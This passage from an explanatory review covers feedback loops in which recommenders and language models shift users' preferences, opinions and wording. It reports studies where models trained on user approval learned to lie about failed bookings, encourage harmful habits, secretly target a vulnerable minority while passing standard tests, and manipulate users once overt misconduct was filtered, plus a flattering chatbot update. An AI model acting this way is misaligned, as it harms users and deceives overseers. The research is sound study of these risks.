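Context swapping made no clear difference to the shift in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more shift only once accuracy was above 60%, so a recommender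 may have to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence on users. Context swapping probably failed because the copies of the user population had become so different that a recommender suited to one no longer suited the next.

A company could set up such an outer loop without intending to. Suppose it gives each of several versions of an assistant its own group of users for three months and keeps the version with the best ratings. This selection will favour a version that made its users easier to please, even if each version was trained to optimise only individual answers.

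### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested language models that learn from a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers on the users' behalf, and the developer trained the next model on those ratings. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The conversations covered four situations, each designed so that harmful behaviour could earn approval:

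- Users in a therapy-like chat want support for a harmful habit.
- Users want to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error.
- Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and would enjoy it in the short term.
- Users ask political questions that give away their own opinion.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the habits, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to leave out the risks of smoking, and to agree with even extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

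Only some of this behaviour changes people. A model that agrees with a user's politics or habit adapts its answer to the user, who may stay the same. In the smoking conversations, however, the model made users much more likely to take the harmful action and benefited from the better ratings that followed. This is the same kind of trade-off as in Krueger and colleagues' tests, made within a two-turn conversation.

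The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like chats responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could earn the highest approval only by treating the two groups differently. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

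The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but instead learned to talk users out of the trip, such as by raising doubts about the weather. Filtering out visible misconduct can therefore push a model towards changing what people want, which is harder to notice. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data.

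Each conversation in these simulations starts with a new user who carries nothing over from earlier rounds, and the rules for approval never change. The study therefore shows a model learning to exploit users' feedback, but not a population that changes and then trains the next model.

The study also involved no real users, which Williams and colleagues attribute to cost and ethical concerns. They argue that real people need not closely resemble the simulated ones, since a small vulnerable minority is enough for a model to learn harmful behavior. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on feedback learned to mislead real evaluators.

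Both sets of experiments used systems that are now old. Krueger and colleagues' recommender was a network with a single layer of 100 units, and Williams and colleagues' models were small even in 2024. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, it became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. Their results show that a standard method can find manipulative strategies, but give little evidence of how often current assistants use them.

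### A penalty based on a model of the user

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a penalty for shifting users' preferences and tested it on a simulated recommender. They used records of past recommendations and clicks to predict how users would respond to a new recommender.

Such records don't include preferences, so the method infers them. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula, the choice model, then uses these preferences to calculate the probability that the user will pick each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones.

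To test a new recommender, the developer has it generate a list, samples the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the list and the choice to the history, and repeats. This simulation forecasts how the user's preferences would develop under that recommender.

The penalty also needs a definition of acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, which they call *safe shifts*. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences. In the other, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which the researchers use to approximate having no recommender.

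They then estimated how much a user with the baseline preferences would have enjoyed the items that the real user picked. If the recommender has changed the user's preferences a lot, this estimate is much lower than the user's actual engagement. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of actual engagement and engagement under each of the two baselines, weighted equally.

The simulated users gradually adjusted their preferences to the content they had come to expect. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows average total scores per user when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The far-sighted recommenders maximized long-term scores, while the short-sighted ones maximized only the next score.

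| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It got the highest engagement, but from items that the same users would have disliked if their preferences had formed under random recommendations. The gap between actual engagement and the engagement those preferences would have produced was 8.6 without the penalty and 0.7 with it.

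The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that the paper describes as slight. The penalized far-sighted recommender had less engagement than the unpenalized short-sighted one. When both far-sighted recommenders were trained on the learned user model instead, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%. A platform that sells advertising might consider either loss too high. It is less clear that users lose anything, because part of the extra engagement came from making them more predictable.

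Penalizing each user's shift separately also gives a larger penalty than penalizing the average shift for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose an assistant moves 2% of its users by 0.5 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the others alone. The population's average moves by only 0.01, so a penalty on the square of that shift is 0.0001. A penalty on the average of the users' squared shifts is 0.005, fifty times as much.

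### When the user model is wrong

A penalty can only penalize shifts that the developer's model of people predicts. Carroll and colleagues could check the model's predictions because they knew the simulated users' true preferences. For the far-sighted recommender without a penalty, the learned model estimated the gap between actual and random-recommendation engagement at 3.5, but the true gap was 8.6. For the penalized recommender, it estimated 1.5, but the true gap was 0.7. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it missed most of the larger shift, probably because few users in the past data had changed that much.

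A developer can't work out how heavy the penalty should be from a correct ranking alone. In the two-group example, a penalty with weight 20 limits the shift in each group to 2.9 points if the developer knows that the feedback strength is 0.25. If the developer wrongly believes it is 0.125, the best forecast for group A seems to be 68.8%. The developer then expects opinion to shift by 2.4 points, but it shifts by 4.7.

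Carroll and colleagues answer that the model learns people's responses from data instead of relying on a programmer's made-up rules. They also gave it a wrong formula for how users choose, and it still predicted preferences nearly as well as a method that was given full information about how the simulated users changed. Errors in the formula made its predictions of users' picks less accurate, which a real company could observe.

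These checks offer less reassurance about real people, whose preferences nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users probably change in more complicated ways, for example because their beliefs about the world change. Dean and colleagues warn that learners trained in simplified simulators can affect users in unforeseen ways once deployed. Chat assistants would be even harder to model, because their users write freely instead of picking from a list, so the developer would have to infer opinions from the text.

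### Penalties that block welcome change

A penalty with an old baseline resists changes of mind that come from good arguments as well as those that come from experience. If an assistant accurately explains what happened to traffic in other cities that charged drivers, and this persuades some readers to support the charge, the penalty is the same as for an equally large shift caused by flattery.

The penalized recommender already has this problem. Its items suited users' initial preferences (a score of 6.21) better than their preferences at the time (5.28). Carroll and colleagues say that a recommender shouldn't try to keep preferences static, which is one reason they added the second baseline. But random recommendations are a poor standard for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to help people change in ways they wouldn't manage alone.

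In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined whether a better objective could avoid this problem. They compared eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts when a person's preferences change.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
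| Final | The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm and makes the AI less capable |
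| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points but makes him a believer, and each later one raises it by 100. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction, measured by his preferences at each moment, converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that serves his initial preferences leaves him alone, unless he was already a believer when it learned them. It then keeps him a believer and draws him back if he loses interest. The last objective in the table allows only inaction, because Bob the believer and Bob the non-believer disagree about everything else.

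The numbers alone don't make the influence bad. They would be the same for a successful education in which Bob hated a difficult subject at first and later loved it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge which influence is legitimate, since the mathematics sometimes can't settle it. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could still make acceptable trade-offs, because people often help each other without a complete theory of what counts as help.

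### Shifts that nobody has an incentive to cause

A developer could instead remove the incentive to change people, without penalizing the change itself. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But a learner can change people even when it has no incentive to. The short-sighted recommender had no reason to change its users' preferences, yet its actual engagement still differed by 3.7 from what it would have been if users had the preferences that random recommendations produce.

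Short-sightedness can also cause harmful influence. In another example from the 2024 paper, clickbait raises engagement at first but makes users lose trust in the recommender. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a more precise way to remove the incentive. They score a recommender as if users' preferences had developed independently of its recommendations, so it can't gain by changing them. They tested three ways of setting these hypothetical preferences in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested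 in anything they saw, so even random recommendations caused some. Accurate recommenders caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. Context swapping looked effective early on but ended with more drift than no intervention.

This simulation does close the feedback loop, because the recommender keeps training on users it has already changed. But its simulated users are only tables of interests and loyalties. None of these studies combines a language model, a penalty on shifting people, and users who carry their changes into the next round of training. Qiu and colleagues didn't retrain the model in their simulation, so the simulation had no training objective they could have added a penalty to.

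An agent without an incentive to cause a change may still take advantage of it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water, while their agent takes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, their agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with no incentive to make users more extreme could still recommend extreme videos to users who have become extreme, which might make them more so.

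Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may meet this condition, because people are used to being pulled in many directions. The two-group example does not meet it, because the bandwagon effect means that even an accurate forecast moves opinion.

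## Experiments on how AI output changes people's judgments and writing

The theory and the simulations assumed how strongly people respond to a model (the feedback strength β). Experiments with people can at least estimate it roughly, although most of them last no more than a day.

### Persuasion in conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and published their analysis plans beforehand. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and then rated it again. The software randomly paired each participant with an AI system or a human who argued for the proposal, or with an AI system that chatted about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders, which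 included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

In the first experiment, the AI systems raised agreement by 12.9 points compared with the non-political chat. Members of the public paid to persuade raised it by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

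The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI system. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims was closely related to how far opinion moved. The number of accurate claims was less closely related to it, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

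These experiments show how far an AI system can move people when it is used to persuade them, but not which way an ordinary assistant moves them. A population's average opinion shifts only if the assistant's answers tend to favor the same side. If an assistant argued for the city's charge with half of its users and against it with the other half, the average might not change at all.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to readers makes them more persuasive. Matz and colleagues found that it did when messages were matched to a reader's psychological profile, while earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. If tailoring adds little, even a developer who wanted to persuade users would have little reason to give them different arguments.

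### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group wrote alone, and the other two had a writing assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to suggest how their text might continue. One of the assisted groups received suggestions supporting the view that social media is good for society, and the other received suggestions supporting the view that it is bad.

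Independent judges then rated the sentences from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Each version of the assistant moved the average post about 0.29 towards the view it favoured, or half a standard deviation. In a survey right after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On average, the assistants moved survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

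The posts moved more than the opinions partly because they contained the assistant's own words. Participants with an assistant took 11.5% of their sentences entirely from its suggestions and wrote another 25% jointly with it. A model trained on these posts would therefore learn a stronger lean than the writers have.

Haste explains some of the effect on the posts. The assistant moved the posts by 0.38 among people who finished within 160 seconds, and still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant favored one side. Even among people whose view it contradicted, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

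The researchers inserted hidden instructions into the participant's text to make the assistant strongly favor one side, because the model otherwise tended to follow whatever opinion the participant had already expressed. An ordinary assistant might therefore reinforce each user's existing view instead of pulling everyone in one direction.

According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering AI replies can make people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else and more trusting of the AI. Trust may therefore change with use, which it does not in Qiu and colleagues' simulation.

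### Better stories with less variety

Homogenization can affect ideas as well as opinions. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to get no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

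Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI model scored 8% higher on novelty and 9% higher on usefulness. Usefulness mainly meant how suitable the story was for its audience and for publication. Writers who scored lowest on a creativity test, which asks for ten unrelated words, gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. The researchers used software to represent each story's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher with access to one idea and 0.72 points higher with access to five. Scores for unassisted writers' stories spanned 8.1 points, so the paper describes these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range. The range depends only on the two most extreme stories, so these percentages don't measure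 how much variety was lost.

The likely reason is that writers stayed close to the ideas they received. Stories written with AI access were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unassisted stories were. Letting writers choose from five ideas made little difference to similarity, perhaps because all five came from the same model.

Readers who rate one story at a time can't see this loss of variety, so a developer who trained a model on their ratings would conclude that the AI's ideas had only improved the stories. Each writer contributed only one story, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who get used to such ideas write more alike even after they stop using them.

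### An AI that exaggerates people's errors

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also tested the step from people to model. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of twelve faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces in each were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad".

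Another 50 people then judged 300 arrays with the classifier. For each array they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, the share of "more sad" initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that array, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

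The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the data contain nothing else to learn, the more common answer is always the best guess, as in the hospital-photo example of Taori and Hashimoto's loop.

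The first group was already correcting the original error, answering "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block but only 51.9% after that. The classifier learned from all the blocks together, so it passed the early error on to people who had also stopped making it.

Another pool of 50 people saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, and their judgments hardly changed. In two more pools, people who were told that the classifier was a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who were told that human answers came from an AI reached 54.6%. The classifier's stronger bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI therefore both contributed to the change in judgments.

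The paper calls this a feedback loop, but the experiment covers only one pass, from people to a classifier to other people. Nobody trained a second classifier on the answers of people influenced by the first. In further rounds, the bias might have kept growing, or people might have started to distrust a classifier that was so often wrong.

Another experiment shows that people learn corrections from an algorithm as readily as errors. 120 people estimated what share of the moving dots on a screen was moving right. Each person worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each, in varying order. One algorithm overestimated the share by 25 points on average, and people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two algorithms' effects were equally strong.

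Glickman and Sharot also tested the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants were repeatedly shown six faces, one of them a white man's, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated photos and 38% afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

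### Performative power

A platform can also change what people do without changing what they think, just by changing what they see first. *Performative power* is the largest average change in outcomes that a platform could cause by replacing its current algorithm with any alternative on a given list:

- performative power = the maximum, over all alternatives, of the average of |outcome under the current algorithm − outcome under the alternative|

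In the two-group example, suppose the developer currently publishes the stable forecast of 76.7% for group A. If the list contains every forecast from 0% to 100%, the largest effect comes from a forecast of 0%, which lowers the share saying yes from 76.7% to 57.5%. Performative power is then about 19 points. If the list contains only forecasts within five points of the current one, performative power is 1.25 points, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the list.

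An investigator doesn't need to test the whole list, because the effect of any one alternative is a lower bound on the maximum. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured such a bound for Google Search from the outside. More than 80 people used a browser extension that rearranged their search results, choosing the arrangement at random for each search, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months.

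Moving the top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the result, clicks on it fell by 66%. The effect was larger on Bing, but that estimate is less certain because participants rarely used Bing.

These are relative changes, and the absolute ones can be small. *Performative Power* (2022) derives a lower bound for search advertising from Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier comparison of the top two advertising slots. The top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per view, a 21% increase over the lower slot's rate, but fewer than one viewer in 200 acted differently.

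A platform's market power over a site depends on how much of the site's traffic passes through the platform, as well as how strongly ranking affects clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example in which 80% of the search traffic to a shopping site comes from Google, and the site ranks first or second for 70% of that traffic. If down-ranking costs the site 53% of those clicks on average, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its search traffic.

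This calculation assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider this reasonable for searches over a short period, since people don't see each other's clicks. It is less reasonable for opinions and other things people choose partly because others have chosen them.

### Parallel music markets

Long before chat assistants, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested what happens when people do see each other's choices. They let 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. The software randomly assigned participants either to choose independently or to join one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

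The experiment involves no AI, but it does contain a feedback loop. The download counts are a very simple model of what people like. Each participant sees the latest counts, and each download updates them. The researchers could also measure a stable signal for each song, its market share among people who chose independently.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the independent participants. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so chance differences in taste can't explain the variation. In a second version of the experiment, participants in the worlds saw songs ordered by downloads instead of randomly, which made success more unequal and harder to predict.

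Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. This result lies between two theoretical cases. Early chance decides everything in the tanh example, while the influence of early chance eventually disappears under Hardt's stable signal principle.

The researchers recruited so many people to make sure that the worlds had become reasonably steady. But differences that looked permanent after several hundred participants could still have been shrinking very slowly as each world moved towards the ranking by quality. Early errors fade slowly because the counts include every earlier download, just as they do when a developer keeps all old training data. If 90% of downloads follow the current counts and the rest follow quality, an early error halves only when the total grows about a thousandfold.

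### How long the effects last

Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only in the same session, and Glickman and Sharot leave the question of whether the effects last to future research. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not originally planned. 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversations.

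Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems' effect was therefore no less durable than the human persuaders'.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, and its effects faded sooner. Its 2,888 participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

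If the effect fades at a constant rate, it halves about every three and a half months, and the remaining 1.9 points will shrink to about 0.3 in another ten months. It may instead have dropped quickly to a level that people keep permanently. The earlier calculation in which weak feedback ran away assumed that people permanently adopt a tenth of each shift. In this experiment, about 15% of the shift remained after ten months, but a single follow-up can't show whether that remainder is permanent.

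People may also talk to an assistant repeatedly, which would renew the effect before it fades. If someone had one such conversation a month, each conversation added the full 12.9 points, and the effect faded at the constant rate above, the total would approach 74 points. Most people don't have room to move that far on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't simply add up. Hackenburg and colleagues identify repeated conversations as a question for future research.

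A participant in the co-writing experiment might return to their old opinion within months, but their post, if published, would still be available as training data.

### Why none of these results is a value for β

The table shows, for three of the experiments, how far people moved divided by how far the AI's output moved. These ratios are rough calculations from the published figures, and the one for survey answers also requires an estimate of how much those answers varied.

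| Outcome | Lean in the output | Change in people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, 30 trials | 25 points too high | 2 points | 0.08 |
| Dots, five blocks with one algorithm | 25 points too high | 5 points | 0.20 |
| Faces, average of six blocks | 15 points above half | 6.4 points | 0.4 |
| Faces, last block | 15 points above half | 11.5 points | 0.75 |
| Posts about social media | 1.7 between the two assistants | 0.58 | 0.34 |
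| Survey answers about social media | 1.7 between the two assistants | 0.34 | 0.2 |

In the two-group example, the forecast that retraining leads to depends on which experiment β is taken from. Retraining would settle at a forecast of 71.7% for group A with a β of 0.08, but would drive the forecast to 100% with a β of 0.75.

The ratios depend on the length of exposure. In the experiment in the second row of the table, a separate group of 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, and their bias was growing by about a point per block. In the faces experiment, the ratio for the last block is nearly twice the average. β describes the full response to a model, but nobody knows where either effect would have levelled off.

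The effects also depend on the topic. People had no stake in the dots or the faces and little opportunity to check their answers. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because they didn't expect people to have entrenched views about it. Across the ten policies that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3 to almost 10 points.

Another problem is that experimenters compare extremes, such as two assistants that argue for opposite sides, while successive versions of a real assistant probably differ much less. In the tanh example, opinion near an even split moves by twice any change in the model's estimate, so a small lean grows into a consensus. But changing the estimate from −1 to 1 moves the same population's opinion from −0.96 to 0.96, a ratio of 0.96, which appears to be just inside the safe range below 1. An experimenter would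 have to compare two models that both report a nearly even split to detect the amplification.

β also describes a whole population, including people who never ask the assistant about the topic. If one person in ten does and the ratio for those people is 0.2, β is only 0.02, provided that they don't influence anyone else. The music markets suggest that they would, which could make β much larger than this. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that a sustained 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when nobody pays people to take part.

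Finally, describing a response that fades takes at least two numbers: how far people move at first, and how much of that movement is left when the developer next collects data. Both could change as people learn how far to trust the assistant.

Researchers could measure these quantities by randomly assigning whole communities to slightly different versions of an assistant for several months, so that the results include people's influence on each other. They would then train each community's next version on what its members wrote, and repeat the process several times.

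## Observations of deployed systems

Until someone runs such an experiment, the full-scale evidence comes from records of systems already in use. Some cover what models learn from people, others cover what people pick up from models, and one study tries to observe the whole loop.

### Conversations and ratings as training data

Developers train on what users write. In 2025, OpenAI told ChatGPT users on its help page *How Your Data Is Used to Improve Model Performance* that it might train on their conversations unless they opted out, but that it excluded business customers' data by default. Anthropic had mostly kept consumer conversations out of training until August 2025, when it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that users of its consumer plans would have to choose whether to allow training. Permission was on by default, so users who didn't want to allow it had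 to turn it off.

Such terms set out what data a company may use, but not how much of it the company trains on or how heavily it weights that data. Opting out can also skew the data. If people who distrust an assistant opt out more often, its next version learns mainly from people who trust it, who are probably the people it influences most.

User ratings have noticeably changed at least one widely used model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Williams and colleagues had produced the same behaviour with simulated users. The episode confirms that users' approval affects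 the model, but it does not show that earlier versions had changed what users approve of.

### Machine-written text on the web

The other route from people to models is web text, and language models now help write a growing part of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited.

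| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Software that detects machine-written text makes many mistakes, so the researchers had to correct for them. They assumed that practically no page from before 2022 was machine-written and counted every detection on those pages as a false alarm. Their main detector raised false alarms on 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They also tested it on texts of known origin, where it caught about 73% of fully machine-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages.

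If 328 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, a detector with these error rates would catch about 238 of them and wrongly flag 30 of the others, for a total of 268. The correction works backward from the number of flagged pages to estimate how many contain AI text, separately for different kinds of page. The estimate is least certain for languages other than English, because more than half of those pages are in languages for which the researchers had no test texts.

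The 24% is the share among all pages in the archive, old and new, so the share among new pages is probably higher. The overall share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026 and was about 17% midway through that period. If half of the archive's pages were replaced each year, which is only a guess, about a third of the new pages would have to contain AI text to produce that rise. The overall share could also keep growing for a while after the share among new pages levelled off. This may be why Visokay and colleagues find an accelerating rise, while the marketing firm Graphite, whose result they cite, found a roughly stable share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026.

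In Hardt's formula for how quickly human text corrects a flawed first model, q is the model's share of the next training set. If q were 0.24, each retraining would remove about three quarters of the remaining error. If people's own posts also moved a tenth of the way towards the model and did not move back, the first model would keep a permanent weight of about 12%. So at today's level of machine-written text, the model's lasting effect on how people write matters more than the text it adds to the web.

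But 24% is only a rough proxy for q. The pages come from many models, including old ones, and developers filter the archive before training. If developers favour well-connected sites, they probably collect less AI text. The figure also includes pages that people wrote and a model only polished. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a post against the city's charge for drivers still adds their own opinion to the data, in wording that is partly the model's.

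### From ChatGPT to podcasts

A model's effect on people's wording is easier to trace than its effect on their opinions. Some early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people do, so a rise in its use in speech can be a sign of the model's influence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in podcasts, and later extended their data to April 2026. They chose speech because people in unscripted conversation have to come up with the words themselves, while writers can paste in a model's words without adopting them.

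Researchers first asked several GPT models to polish or rephrase texts that people had written before ChatGPT, and scored each word by how much more common it became. They then transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that the models neither favoured nor avoided, so that the combination matched the word's frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

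The table compares the share of episodes that contained "delve" with this estimate.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise is clearest in science and technology (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). It is just short of statistical significance in education, and sports podcasts show a slight decline.

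The pattern extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common. Thirteen of the increases and two of the decreases were statistically credible. When the researchers repeated the analysis with made-up release dates from before ChatGPT existed, the favoured words showed no such acceleration. This makes it unlikely that the models had simply picked up words already becoming fashionable.

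The later decline of "delve" has two possible explanations. Around mid-2024, people began to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing, and some may have avoided it to sound authentic. OpenAI's newer models also use it less than people do, so the decline may instead reflect people continuing to imitate the models. Yakura and colleagues favour the first explanation, and another of their findings supports it. If people also copied ChatGPT's omissions, the words it tends to avoid should have become rarer in speech, but they generally did not.

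If this explanation is right, the feedback strength β for this word changed from positive to negative within about two years because people had learned where the word came from. A distribution map can't represent this change. The result is also somewhat hopeful, since people corrected for the influence once they noticed it. They may find this harder with opinions, where the influence is less obvious.

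The podcasts don't show who had used ChatGPT, and some speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues or from articles that a model had edited. To test direct influence, the researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used a word in 58% of cases if the chatbot had used it, and in 23% if the chatbot had used the synonym. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

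Switching the chatbot entirely from one synonym to the other therefore moved people's choice by about 35 points out of 100. This ratio of 0.35 is similar to some of those found in the laboratory for judgments and writing, but it was measured a few minutes after a single game, using words that hardly anyone has a reason to resist.

### Whether different assistants push the same way

The effect on a whole population depends on how similar the assistants are. If all of them are biased in the same direction, they act like a single model with a larger β, as the two developers did in the two-group example.

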